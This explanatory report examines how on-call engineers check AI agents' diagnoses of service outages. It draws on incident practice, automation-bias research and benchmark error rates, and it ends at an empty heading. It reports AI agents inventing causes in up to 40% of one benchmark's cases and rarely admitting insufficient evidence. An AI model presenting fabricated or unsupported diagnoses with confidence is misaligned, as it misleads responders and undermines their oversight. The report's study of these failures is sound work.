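# Human oversight of AI-assisted incident response: how on-call engineers can check a machine's diagnosis under time pressure

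## How an incident is handled and where an AI diagnosis enters

Companies that run online services keep engineers on call, and the engineer on shift has to respond when the service breaks. An incident is an unplanned failure or degradation of a running service that needs an urgent response. AI agents, which are language models with tools for querying logs, metrics and code, now do part of the work. They investigate the failure during its first minutes and report a probable cause, the AI diagnosis. Some also propose or carry out a fix. Human oversight of AI-assisted incident response means that the on-call engineer checks the diagnosis before anyone acts on it. Researchers have run few experiments in which on-call engineers do this, so much of the evidence about such checks comes from other fields, such as medicine and aviation.

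### From the page to the postmortem

Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, had a major outage on 18 November 2025. Its minute-by-minute account (Cloudflare, 2025) covers every stage of an incident and mentions no AI agent, so it shows how people do the work unaided.

At 11:05 UTC engineers changed access permissions in a database. The change made one query return duplicate rows, which doubled the size of its output, a configuration file for the system that detects bots. The software that routes customers' traffic had a fixed limit for this file and crashed when it read the larger version. Customers' sites began returning errors at 11:28.

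At Cloudflare, an automated test raised the alert at 11:31, an engineer started investigating at 11:32, and the incident call opened at 11:35. A page is an alert that needs a person's attention at once, and the responder is the engineer who receives it and works on the incident. The responder first has to establish who is affected and how badly. Most organisations grade this on a short scale of severity levels, often with "SEV-1" as the worst, and use the level to decide how many people to call in. According to Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, this grading takes engineering judgement and, often, calm under pressure.

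Some of the engineers then suspected an attack, a working theory that turned out to be wrong. The errors kept stopping and starting, which internal faults seldom do, and Cloudflare's status page happened to fail at the same time, although it runs entirely outside the company's own infrastructure. The errors were intermittent because the database rebuilt the file every five minutes and produced a good or a bad copy depending on which part of the cluster ran the query. The first visible symptom was slow responses from Workers KV, a storage service that other Cloudflare products depend on, so the team also tried to relieve that service by redirecting traffic and limiting accounts.

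At 13:05 the engineers switched Workers KV and the company's login product to an older version of the routing software, which reduced the harm to users. This was a mitigation, an action that stops or reduces harm whether or not anyone knows the cause. By 13:37 the team was confident that the bot-detection file had triggered the outage. At 14:24 it stopped the production of new files and saw the service recover in a test with an old one. At 14:30 it sent the old file to the whole network, and most services came back. Confirming the recovery took another two and a half hours, because a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed the customer dashboard and other services needed a restart. Cloudflare gives 17:06 as the end of the incident. The last stage is the review that engineers call a postmortem. Cloudflare's published account serves as this review and lists planned repairs, such as more switches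 for turning features off globally.

An incident of this size also needs an incident commander, who coordinates the response and assigns people, usually without debugging. Google's *Incident Response* traces the role to a command system that firefighters set up in 1968 for wildfires. Whoever declares the incident typically becomes commander and holds every role they have not yet delegated. Great Circle's *Why is it important to separate the Incident Commander and Tech Lead* (2018) calls combining command with the technical lead "a recipe for trouble", because one person can hardly switch between the two jobs. Small incidents, however, typically get a single engineer, so the person who has to check an AI diagnosis at night is often also the one who decides whom to wake and what to tell customers.

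### Restoring service before anyone understands the failure

Cloudflare's engineers gave users some relief half an hour before they were sure of the trigger. Reliability engineers deliberately mitigate an incident before diagnosing its cause. Google warns responders that their first instinct in a major outage may be to look for the root cause, and tells them to ignore that instinct. It has them assess the impact, mitigate it, analyse the root cause, and afterwards repair the fault and write the postmortem. Root cause analysis means finding what made the system fail, though many practitioners prefer to speak of several contributing factors.

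Academic descriptions often reverse this order and put diagnosis before mitigation. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) lists six stages: detect, triage, localize, diagnose, mitigate and learn. The difference between the two orders is smaller than it seems, because mitigation requires some knowledge of the fault but rarely all of it. Google argues that responders only need to know where the cause is to stop the harm. They can then use a generic mitigation, a standard action that works against many faults, such as rolling back the latest release, steering traffic away from one region, restarting a service or adding capacity.

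During one Google outage, customers in Europe could not create new computing clusters for 6 hours and 40 minutes. By 9:56 in the morning the responders had traced the failure to a corrupt software image, but they had no tool for a quick rollback and started to rebuild the configuration instead. Errors reached zero at 12:11. The company's reviewers concluded that rolling back all images to a known good state would have ended the harm by 10:00, over two hours earlier.

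A mitigation that leaves the cause in place carries the risk that the problem will return. Zhao and colleagues describe a payment service whose new release stores objects in a cache that never stops growing. Restarting the service brings response times down only until the cache fills again, while rolling back the release removes the fault. A temporary fix may still be the right choice at night, and O'Reilly's *Generic mitigations* points out that nobody needs to wake an expert at 2 a.m. if the mitigation will hold until morning. But somebody has to find the cause eventually. In 2017 a bug made Google Home speakers fetch voice-recognition files 50 times more often than they should. An engineer noticed the extra traffic on 22 May and stopped the release. A colleague linked it to a known bug, which explained only part of the traffic, and the team resumed the release based on that incomplete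 diagnosis. Google reports that mitigations stopped the harm three separate times, but users still lost half of their requests in the first weekend of June.

Engineers therefore track two durations. In *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages*, Carlesso and Medrano Llamas (2026) distinguish mean time to mitigation, the average time until the harm stops, from mean time to repair, the average time until the full fix. (SREs are site reliability engineers, who keep services running.) Cloudflare reached partial relief 97 minutes after the first customer errors, recovery of most services after about three hours, and full recovery after more than five and a half hours.

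An AI diagnosis can help responders restore service or explain the failure afterwards, and the two uses call for different checks. A responder choosing between a rollback and a traffic shift needs to know whether the agent has located the fault correctly. She can check the rest of its explanation after service is restored.

### What an AI agent does after a page

Alex Palcuie, who keeps the Claude models running at the AI company Anthropic, gives his agent the query behind the alert. The agent splits the numbers by region and error code and compares them with last week's traffic. Palcuie explains in *Can Claude Fix Itself?* that it can then follow one failing request through every system that handled it and build a timeline, which may show, for instance, that the request bounced between three servers until a ten-second limit expired. The agent also lists the releases, configuration changes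 and feature switches from around the time the incident began, and reads the code behind the suspicious ones. A responder who needs five to ten minutes to reach a computer finds this work already done.

Google uses AI even earlier in the process. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes Google's AI Alert system, which intercepts an alert before it reaches a person and has about two minutes to search monitoring data, logs, change records and similar past incidents. It cannot change anything in production, and it links each finding to the source data. A companion system, Incident Hypothesis, then offers the engineer "a single, credible lead" on the cause and steps for verifying it.

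At Meta, the agent Diviner assigns questions to several workers that run in parallel and marks each hypothesis as supported, refuted or unresolved. Ghosh, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Diviner* that the agent produced its first useful hypothesis after a median of 7.0 minutes and its final conclusion after about 15. Some investigations start from more sensitive alerts, roughly half an hour before the incident crosses the threshold for calling a responder, so the diagnosis can be finished before anyone is called. Diviner only advises, and people choose the mitigation.

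Other agents recommend an action along with the diagnosis. In a simulated outage that Carlesso and Medrano Llamas walk through, Google's command-line agent gathers the incident data, looks for correlated measurements, analyses the logs and recommends a restart, with the command's parameters already filled in. The engineer reads the plan, finds it solid and approves it, but the restart fails. The agent then establishes that no other job on the same cluster is in trouble, which suggests that the fault lies in the service's own program or configuration. In under two minutes it finds a faulty configuration change and drafts a correction. In this example, an experienced engineer's review let through a fix that did not work, but it is a demonstration by Google employees of a Google product, so it is not evidence of how often this happens.

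### Where the conclusion reaches the person

Palcuie divides a responder's work into four stages, using a scheme that a US Air Force colonel devised to explain why some fighter pilots kept winning in inferior aircraft. The responder observes what is happening, orients by forming a model of what it means, decides what to do, and acts. The situation then changes, and the loop starts again. He finds language models "superhuman" at observing, dangerous at orienting, and hard to judge at deciding and acting.

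Palcuie supports the first verdict with an incident on a New Year's Eve, when Claude Opus 4.5 was returning server errors. The agent found the software fault within seconds and kept investigating. The failing requests each carried exactly 22 images and came from about 200 accounts, part of a batch of roughly 4,000 registered in the same period from one email template. The agent concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie says he would have filed a bug report and never called the team that handles account abuse.

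He bases the second verdict on a failure his team sees often. Claude's servers keep intermediate results in a cache, and when the cache is lost, they have to reprocess many prompts. On a graph, requests roughly double just as errors appear. Each time he showed the agent such a graph, it identified the rise in requests as the cause and recommended adding servers, when the remedy was to repair the cache. He corrected it six or seven times. A written note about this pattern helped with no others, and he expects that a newcomer to the team would immediately believe the servers lacked capacity. This is one engineer's experience with his employer's product, though an Anthropic employee has little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses. Meta's figures are consistent with his account, as Diviner named the exact cause in 45% of the investigations that Ghosh and colleagues scored.

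In these terms, the AI agent observes and orients, and the engineer joins the loop at the decision stage without having seen any of the evidence. To check the diagnosis, she has to go back and observe for herself, which is the stage where the agent's speed advantage over her is greatest.

### What can go wrong, and what the check costs

Researchers have names for the ways people mishandle automated advice. Suppose the payment release with the growing cache has gone out, and the agent's diagnosis is an overloaded database.

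- *Automation bias* is the tendency to let an automated recommendation replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence: the responder reads "database overload" and never opens the list of recent releases.
- A *commission error* is acting on a wrong automated recommendation: she moves the service to a standby database, which cures nothing and interrupts payments a second time.
- An *omission error* is missing a problem because the automation did not report it: the agent's summary leaves out a growing queue of unprocessed orders, and she learns of it from customers.
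- *Anchoring* is judging too close to the first answer seen, even after looking at further evidence: she does find the new release, and decides that it must have overloaded the database.
- *Overreliance* is accepting AI output in cases where it is wrong: a team that follows eight of the agent's ten wrong diagnoses overrelies on it, however well it uses the correct ones.

Surveys from 2026 suggest that AI now usually recommends an action and a person triggers it. TechTarget's *AgenticOps for infrastructure faces a deterministic dilemma* (2026) reports on a May poll by the analyst firm theCUBE Research, which asked 330 IT professionals how they use AI in networking decisions. Ten per cent took only recommendations, 60% took recommendations and started the automation by hand, and 28.5% let the AI act by itself, up from about 20% in most earlier rounds. The poll covered networking, so it is only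 a rough guide to on-call incident response. In another May survey, by the analyst firm Omdia, 81% of 400 IT and cybersecurity professionals in North America were using, piloting or planning to use agents in IT operations. Automated action is rarer in research systems. Only two of the 22 that Zhao and colleagues audited could change anything in a running service.

The person who triggers the action has to check the diagnosis, often while tired. Palcuie describes going from sleep to taking command in half a second, and engineers on small rotas who are paged at 3 a.m. and again at 4:30, then have a team meeting at 9. Google's engineers typically have five minutes to acknowledge a page. In a vendor survey carried by Business Wire, almost 60% of organisations put their mean time to resolve a critical incident at between 30 minutes and two hours. A ten-minute check would take between a twelfth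 and a third of that time. In the same survey, 61% said downtime costs them at least $50,000 an hour, and at that rate ten minutes costs about $8,300. A wrong theory can cost far more. Cloudflare's engineers took two hours and five minutes from the start of their investigation to settle on the right file, and they spent part of that time suspecting an attack. The responder has to weigh the cost of checking against the cost of a wrong theory before she knows whether the diagnosis is right.

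## Why responders accept a machine's conclusion under time pressure

Few responders make that calculation deliberately. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) draws on research from several disciplines and concludes that overreliance is typically unintentional. It also distinguishes overreliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. Someone who wants to save time or effort may rely on a system she does not much trust. A responder can therefore doubt the agent and still act on its diagnosis at 3 a.m. because it is the only one she has. The experiments that help explain this behaviour tested pathologists, physicians and members of the public rather than on-call engineers.

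### A concept from aviation

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation, and Mosier and Skitka introduced the term. It can affect even careful people. In *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, a conference talk about AI in incidents, Reed describes an autopilot that keeps a plane flying straight despite a faulty rudder. The autopilot corrects more and more until it reaches its design limit. Then it switches off, and the plane veers violently to one side. Until then, the pilots see nothing unusual. Reed, who manages incident operations at the financial company Chime, sees a similar pattern in autoscaling, which adds servers as load rises and can hide a fault from engineers until another service fails.

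In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey used attention to explain both automation bias and complacency, the habit of no longer monitoring a system that seems to work. People have limited attention and shift it away from tasks that a machine appears to be handling. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) report in *Stuck on Suggestions* that most research links automation bias to doing several tasks at once. A responder who is debugging, deciding whom to wake and writing to customers is in that position. But researchers have also observed the bias in people doing a single task, which suggests that the difficulty of verifying a machine's output contributes independently.

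### Why a ready answer is hard to set aside

Without an agent, a responder has to look at several graphs and logs before she can name a cause, and she may notice things she was not looking for. A finished diagnosis removes the reason to search. Experts can miss errors even with the evidence in front of them. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which experts used AI labels to find dividing cells in tissue images. The researchers had planted false labels, and the experts failed to reject a significant number of them. The 2026 paper cites a meta-analysis of medical studies in which wrong advice from a decision-support system raised the likelihood of an incorrect clinical judgement by 26%.

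Anchoring can affect even a responder who does search further. In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) tested how much advice sways people choosing between named diagnoses, as a responder does. They gave 81 laypeople eight patient descriptions each, with three possible illnesses to choose from. After choosing, the participants heard a recorded AI recommendation that confirmed or contradicted their choice, then chose again. They changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of trials where the AI contradicted them and 1.2% of those where it agreed. The researchers scored no option as correct, so the experiment measures how strongly advice sways people, not how often it misleads them. Engineers know their systems better than laypeople know illnesses, so a contradiction would probably sway them less.

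AI advice that agrees with a responder's own view carries a risk too. In the 2024 paper by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. When the final answer was wrong, advice close to the pathologist's first estimate had a weight of 0.60 in that answer, against 0.25 for the first estimate itself. When the advice in these cases was far from the first estimate, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. The pathologists also felt more confident when the AI agreed with them, at 3.87 on a five-point scale against 3.24. The exact weights are somewhat uncertain, because a statistical model has trouble separating two numbers that are close together, but the pattern still matters for incidents. If an AI agent had supported the Cloudflare engineers' early suspicion of an attack, they would probably have found that theory harder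 to drop.

The wording of a diagnosis can hide how uncertain it is. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that users mistake language models' fluent writing, clear structure and frequent citations for signs of reliability. The models cannot yet express their own uncertainty reliably, so a guess may read the same as a well-supported finding. Reed points out that engineers on an incident call listen for tone. A colleague who stresses the word "think" in "I think we should do this" is giving a warning, but an AI-written message carries no such signal, so readers supply their own tone. However, a human-sounding voice may matter less than one would expect. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues played their recommendations in a warm, human-like voice and in a flat, mechanical one. Participants heard the two voices as markedly different, but the voice did not change how far they followed the advice. Both versions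 used the same words, so the experiment did not test whether more hesitant wording would have helped.

Checking takes effort, and skipping it can be reasonable. Suppose that acting on a wrong diagnosis wastes an hour and that a ten-minute check always exposes the error. Checking every diagnosis then saves time on average only if the agent is wrong in more than one in six incidents. In practice, checks miss some errors, which raises this threshold, but some wrong fixes waste far more than an hour, which lowers it. When the responder is paged, she knows the check will take ten minutes, but not how often the agent is wrong, how often the check misses an error, or how much time a wrong fix would waste.

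She does have her experience of the agent, but a record of correct answers can mislead her. An agent that is wrong once in five incidents, often enough to make the ten-minute check worthwhile, still gets ten diagnoses in a row right about 11% of the time. If nine engineers on a rota have each seen ten diagnoses, on average one has never seen the agent fail. That engineer will see little reason to check the eleventh. Research that Rosbach and colleagues cite found that people tend to follow automation once they trust it more than their own judgement. This effect should grow stronger as agents improve, because engineers will see fewer failures. Meta's Diviner misses the exact cause more often than not, so engineers who work with it will soon see it fail.

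When several parties handle a diagnosis, each may assume that another has verified it. Reed recounts a story he heard from other engineers about a company that was moving a service from Java to Go. The Go version mishandled some data and caused an incident. The responders knew little Go, so they had an AI model translate the missing piece from Java. They could hardly review the result, it had no tests, and it caused another incident. Reed guesses that this made the original incident two to three times longer, though he says he cannot prove it. He is more certain that if the incident commander had known about the AI, they would have called in more people and probably found someone who knew Go. The AI produced a fix, not a diagnosis, but the commander's false assumption that people who understood the code had written or checked it could arise just as easily with a diagnosis.

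Fatigue and diffused responsibility have the weakest evidence of these mechanisms. The registration of a trial with physicians, which MedPath reproduces, lists both, along with time constraints, as conditions that may worsen automation bias. It records what the researchers suspected before the trial began and contains no measurements. Fatigue is a plausible factor for engineers who are paged twice in one night. Ibrahim and colleagues say people have a limited capacity for thinking and may fall back on a model's output when a task exceeds it. Lack of sleep presumably reduces that capacity.

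### The efficiency-thoroughness trade-off

Resisting any of these tendencies takes time, and responders have little of it during an incident. In 2009 the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel named the general pattern the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off. As Reed explains it, people and organisations have to divide their time and effort between preparing to do something and doing it. They favour thoroughness where safety and quality matter most, and efficiency where output matters most. They cannot maximise both, and useful work needs a minimum of each.

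In an incident, preparing means diagnosing the problem, and doing means applying a mitigation. The harm from each minute of downtime is visible, while an unchecked diagnosis seems harmless until it turns out to be wrong. A responder under pressure therefore has reason to read fewer logs and stay close to the first answer. She is also less likely to question a confidently worded summary or ask the commander whether anyone has verified it. In Reed's view, an incident means that somebody has already bet on efficiency and lost, and a responder who hopes AI will solve the problem quickly is making the same bet again.

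The trade-off is weak as a theory because it can describe almost any shortcut after the fact, so an experiment could hardly refute it. The efficient choice is also not always a mistake. Google's rule of mitigating before diagnosing gives up thoroughness deliberately and for good reason. The trade-off is more useful as a claim that people will drop the step that seems to take the most effort for what it achieves. That step is the check when a diagnosis is already on the screen, but people may skip the machine instead if consulting it takes effort.

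### Experiments with a time limit

To measure how far people follow advice, psychologists often use the *weight of advice*. It applies to numerical estimates and compares how far a person moved with how far the advice was from her starting point:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a responder estimates that an outage affects 20% of users, then revises her estimate to 50% after seeing the agent's estimate of 60%. The weight of advice is (50 − 20) / (60 − 20), or 0.75, because she moved three-quarters of the way towards the agent's estimate. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, 1 means she adopted it completely, and a negative weight means she moved away from it. According to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite, a weight of about 0.5 is generally rational when the advice is well intentioned and independent of one's own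 estimate, yet people move only about 30% of the way on average. A high weight is therefore not an error in itself, but it does harm when the advice is worse than the person's own estimate.

Both pathology papers use a variant that always lies between 0 and 1. It divides the distance the person moved by the sum of that distance and the distance still left between her estimate and the advice. In the example this gives 30 / (30 + 10), again 0.75. The two measures differ when someone moves away from the advice. If the responder had lowered her estimate to 10%, the weight of advice would be −0.25, but the variant would be 10 / (10 + 50), or 0.17, which would count her rejection of the advice as slight reliance on it.

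In the experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and again at least two weeks later with the predictions of a working AI model. The model was accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, ten of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The image blurred after three-quarters of that time, but the experts could still answer after the countdown ended. The 2024 and 2026 papers describe the same number of participants with identical ages and experience, so they almost certainly analyse the same experiment, and the later paper does not independently confirm the earlier one.

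The 2024 analysis found that mean reliance on the AI rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it. In 2026 the researchers left out cases in which all the estimates were identical and obtained 0.48 and 0.54. The rise was statistically significant both times. The other main results come from the 2026 paper:

| Measure | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error without AI (percentage points) | 13.55 | 15.29 |
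| Mean error with AI (percentage points) | 11.74 | 12.23 |
| Correct judgements that experts reversed after wrong AI advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Mean error in those reversed cases (percentage points) | 19.42 | 27.79 |

For the third row, Rosbach and colleagues counted a judgement as correct if it placed the tissue on the right side of 25% tumour cells, a threshold that matters for DNA sequencing. In about 7% of assessments, both with and without the countdown, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing incorrect AI advice, so time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent. In another 29 cases, correct advice led an expert to correct a mistake. The AI also reduced the average error, so teaching these experts to ignore it would have made them less accurate.

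The 7% figure may understate or overstate how often the AI misled experts. It is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the share must be higher among cases where an expert was right and the AI wrong. But the 7% also includes changes that some experts would have made on a second look at the same image without AI, and no group repeated the task without AI to show how many.

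Rosbach and colleagues have better evidence that time pressure increased average reliance than that it made automation bias more severe. They base the claim about severity on the mean error in the reversed cases, which grew by more than eight points. But each average rests on 19 cases, and the errors within each group varied widely, with standard deviations of 17 and 21 points. A gap of eight points could easily arise by chance in samples of that size, and the researchers did not test it for significance.

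Other experiments on time pressure have produced conflicting results. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Rice and others, in which people relied more on automation when time was short, and a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey, in which they relied on it less. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite an experiment on predicting students' performance, in which participants disagreed with incorrect AI predictions more often when they had 25 seconds than when they had 10. A study of consumers' price judgements found no effect of time pressure on anchoring. One software study that Rosbach and colleagues discussed in 2024 found that testers under time pressure did not choose significantly more tests that merely confirm that a program works.

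The efficiency-thoroughness trade-off is consistent with these results if the step that takes the most effort differs between tasks. In the pathology experiment, the AI's number appeared beside the image and took no effort to read. Where people must first interpret an aid, or can reach their own judgement faster than they can consult it, a deadline may lead them to rely on themselves. This explanation is possible, but the experiments do not establish it. An AI diagnosis in an incident is closer to the pathology set-up, since it usually arrives before the responder has opened anything else.

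The time pressure in the study differed from the pressure during an incident, however. A pathologist with ten seconds has no time to check anything, while a responder has minutes and chooses how to spend them. Rosbach and colleagues note a similar difference in their own field, where pressure comes from the number of cases waiting rather than a time limit on each one. The experts had also made their own estimates in the first round, whereas a responder often reads the agent's diagnosis before forming any view.

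### Whether training or experience protects people

In a randomised trial, training in how AI models fail did not fully protect physicians from a model's mistakes. NEJM Clinician reports that 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six invented patient cases. They could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o), and about 70% did. Its suggestions were free of errors for one group, while the researchers had inserted clinically significant mistakes for the other. The physicians who received the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

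The course therefore did not make the physicians immune to automation bias. The trial can't show whether it helped at all, because every participant had taken it. The preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, stresses that using the model was voluntary, so an optional tool evidently does harm when people choose to open it and it is wrong. That makes the result more relevant to on-call work, where a responder can usually ignore the agent.

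Professional experience seems to offer some protection. In the pathology experiment, Rosbach and colleagues sorted the experts into four bands, from under five years of practice to over fifteen. Reliance on the AI fell by 0.06 on the 0-to-1 scale with each step up in experience, so the most experienced group relied on it about 0.18 less than the newest. The size of the difference is uncertain because the lowest band had only two participants. The measure also combines reliance on good and bad advice, so it does not show that experienced experts were better at spotting bad advice.

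The experts were more confident in their estimates with AI than without it, averaging 3.64 versus 3.30 on the five-point scale. Those who were more confident while using the AI also relied on it more. A responder's confidence after reading a diagnosis is therefore poor evidence that she has checked it, and an incident commander will learn more by asking what she looked at than by asking whether she is sure.

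### What is known about engineers

*Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 119 software practitioners in 17 countries. Most would not be comfortable putting model-written code into production without human review. A minority would, and a smaller group would do so only for non-critical tasks. Yet about half often or very often turned to a language model before documentation or colleagues, and senior engineers did so less than others.

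These answers are compatible, because an engineer can review everything a model gives her and still consult it first. But if she consults it first during an incident, she may anchor on its answer and start her review from there. One participant, asked what would happen if the models were unavailable, said they would wait for the models to come back, which nobody can do during an outage.

The survey is only indirect evidence about incidents. Ten of the participants were DevOps engineers, whose work is closest to on-call operations, and the question about review concerned code, which engineers normally have time to read. People also tend to describe their habits favourably. Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. For most of the questions about addiction-like behaviour, such as irritability when a model is unavailable, more than half of the participants chose "often" or "very often". But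 when answering in their own words, 35 of the 119 wrote that losing the models would have little or no effect on their work. The multiple-choice answers may exaggerate how much these engineers depend on the models.

Public reports of AI failures include cases of overreliance. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models classify 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI. These entries are not incidents in the on-call sense. All three models agreed that 147 entries, or 11%, involved people who relied on a system without adequate verification or supervision. One of the researchers coded 100 of the entries by hand and agreed with the models on 78, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance. The 11% does not measure how often users overrely on AI, because the database contains cases that went wrong and were reported, such as one in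 which lawyers filed a court brief with six citations that a language model had invented.

Wrong advice has pulled physicians and pathologists away from better answers, and there is no evident reason why engineers would be an exception. The size of the effect will probably differ, however. A pathologist can move halfway towards a wrong percentage, but there is no halfway point between an overloaded database and a faulty release, so a responder who gives in to a wrong diagnosis may adopt all of it. Studies in other fields have not proven that time pressure makes people accept more wrong answers. Unlike the pathologists, engineers can query the running service and see within minutes whether it behaves as the diagnosis predicts, if they take those minutes before they act.

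## How often AI diagnoses are wrong, and what the errors look like

Whether checking a diagnosis is worth the time depends on how often the agent is wrong. The best field evidence comes from Meta, where Diviner identified the exact cause in fewer than half of the investigations the company scored. Error rates in benchmarks range from roughly 25% to more than 95%, depending on the model, the data it receives and what the researchers count as a correct answer.

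### Diviner's record at Meta

After an incident, Meta uses a language model as a judge. The judge compares the agent's saved investigation with the cause that responders later established, which the agent could not see while it worked. Ghosh and colleagues report three separate scores:

- *Exact cause*, 45% of investigations. The agent named the specific mechanism behind the failure. It gets no credit for restating the symptoms or naming only the affected component.
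- *Useful direction*, 60% of investigations. The agent narrowed the search to the right subsystem or mechanism and had current evidence for doing so. Broad guesses earn nothing.
- *Groundedness*, 80% on average. This is the degree to which the agent's statements, and its changes of hypothesis along the way, follow from the evidence it cites. The judge takes off points for unsupported details, contradictions and failed queries that the agent treated as findings.

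If every exact answer also counted as a useful direction, another 15% of investigations gave a useful direction without identifying the exact cause, and 40% did neither. When evidence runs short, Diviner can return a partial assessment that lists the gaps. Such a report also fails the test for an exact cause, so the 55% of investigations that failed did not necessarily all mislead responders. Ghosh and colleagues do not report how often Diviner presented a wrong cause as its conclusion, which is the figure responders would most want.

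The 45% may be too favourable. Meta scored only incidents with a reliable reviewed cause, so the figure leaves out those nobody could explain, which were presumably among the hardest. The team that built the system also evaluated it. Two experts scored a sample of investigations to validate the judge, but the paper does not report how often they agreed with it.

Accuracy varied with the kind of fault:

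| Cause of the incident | Exact cause | Useful direction | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, hardware and network | 55% | 65% | 80% |
| Traffic, scaling and load | 42% | 65% | 74% |
| Slower performance | 41% | 55% | 61% |
| Too little capacity or quota | 40% | 55% | 69% |
| Code release or defect | 40% | 54% | 67% |
| Publishing of machine-learning models | 38% | 46% | 72% |
| Memory leak or exhausted resources | 30% | 45% | 66% |
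| Rollout of an experiment | 25% | 36% | 62% |

These figures must cover a different set of investigations from the overall scores, because no category exceeds the overall groundedness of 80%. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the differences largely to the evidence the agent can reach. Infrastructure faults often show up directly in measurements. To trace a fault to an experiment, the agent needs a history of who was in the experiment and when, and then has to separate cause from coincidence. The payment release whose cache kept growing would count as a memory leak, which is the second-weakest category.

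Another company's agent may not reach 45%. Diviner draws on several thousand reviewed incidents and on diagnostic procedures written by the engineers who own each service. In a comparison, Claude scored 30% for identifying the exact cause with these resources and 11 points less without them (95% confidence interval for the difference, 3 to 20 points). Both scores are averages over past incidents, so they are not directly comparable with the 45%, but they suggest that a general model with access to the logs will do considerably worse than Diviner.

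### Why a well-supported report can name the wrong cause

Diviner's groundedness is much higher than its accuracy because a statement counts as grounded if it follows from the cited evidence, even when that evidence fits several other explanations. At Meta, a surge of rejected requests and crashing processes can come from a failure in another service, test traffic, a software or configuration change, or requests in an incompatible format. A report may correctly show the crashes, when they began and a release that went out just before, but the release may not have caused them. The groundedness score is also an average, so nine sound statements can outweigh the one the responder acts on, an unsupported claim that the release caused the crashes.

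Agents also reach correct diagnoses on incomplete evidence. In *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), a benchmark of faults in cloud applications, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 0.68 on each of two applications, but it gathered all the required evidence in only about 40% of investigations. Its diagnosis was correct but its evidence was incomplete in 33.1% of cases on one application and 29.4% on the other.

OpenRCA 2.0, which labels each step of the causal chain in 500 cases, shows a similar gap. According to Zhao and colleagues, agents named the correct service in 76.0% of cases, but only 61.5% held up when the benchmark also required a verified causal path, and 20.7% when it required the complete set of causes. *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark for faults in data systems, calls a correct answer without this support a lucky guess.

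A responder about to roll back a release mainly needs to know which service to roll back, so the 76% is closer to the accuracy she can count on. Whoever writes the postmortem should keep the 20.7% in mind. A lucky guess restores service as well as a sound diagnosis does, but it is little evidence that the next diagnosis will be right.

### What the 2026 benchmarks tested

Most benchmarks give a model the records of a failure whose cause the researchers already know. For *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), Riddell, Riddell and colleagues ran 48,000 simulated diagnoses with six open models: two versions of Qwen 3, Llama 3.2, Llama 3.3, Command R+ and a version of DeepSeek-R1. To test reasoning alone, they supplied ready-made alerts and a map of the system, and every case had a single fault. A diagnosis counted as correct if it named both the faulty component and the type of fault.

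The larger Qwen model did best. In its best set-up, its first answer was correct in 31% of cases on a system with 24 components and five types of fault, and in 3.5% on a system with 60 components and 15 types. With three guesses per case, the figures rose to 36% and 8.8%. The first-answer results are well above the 2% and 0.1% expected by chance, but far too low for a responder to act on unchecked. Letting the models investigate step by step with tools, as an AI agent does, improved results on this measure little or not at all compared with giving them everything at once, and it made the smallest models much worse.

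The larger of those two systems comes from OpenRCA, the predecessor of OpenRCA 2.0. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026) describes OpenRCA as 335 real-world cases from a telecom company, a bank and an online market. The strongest earlier result that *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) found came from RCAFlow, a system that scored about 40 out of 100 on the bank's cases, 34 on the market's and 47 on the telecom company's. Without its written knowledge base, its scores fell to between 10 and 16. The knowledge base combined diagnostic procedures with descriptions of the tools, so the test doesn't separate their effects. Still, the drop fits Meta's experience that models need a lot of local knowledge.

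A responder may also paste a short description of the problem into a chatbot. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar task on 950 public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. The researchers removed sentences that gave away the cause and asked eight models to name it from the title and a summary, without logs or tools. They checked 375 of the answers by hand, 125 each from GPT-4.1, Qwen3-32B and a version of DeepSeek-R1. Of these, 99 (26.4%) were correct, and only seven of those were precise. The three models were almost equally accurate. The annotators found an acknowledgment of insufficient evidence in only 16 of the 276 answers they marked wrong.

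ORCA-bench comes closer to on-call work because it sets 1,079 tasks on a live system and gives agents access to code and monitoring data. Zhao and colleagues report that agents invented causes in up to 40% of its cases, but that is the worst result and doesn't show how often agents typically err.

The models named in these papers are all older than the leading models of October 2026. The newest model in Tran and colleagues' work, GPT-5.2, was not among the three whose answers they checked by hand. Riddell and colleagues left out commercial models because they think companies should host such a tool themselves for privacy and security. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes on the same cases, but none of these papers measures how many fewer. Real incidents can also be harder than the tests. Zhao and colleagues point out that benchmarks commonly assume one deliberately introduced fault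 and a known list of possible causes, while production failures may involve several interacting faults or a cause outside the company's own systems.

### How a score can reward the wrong cause

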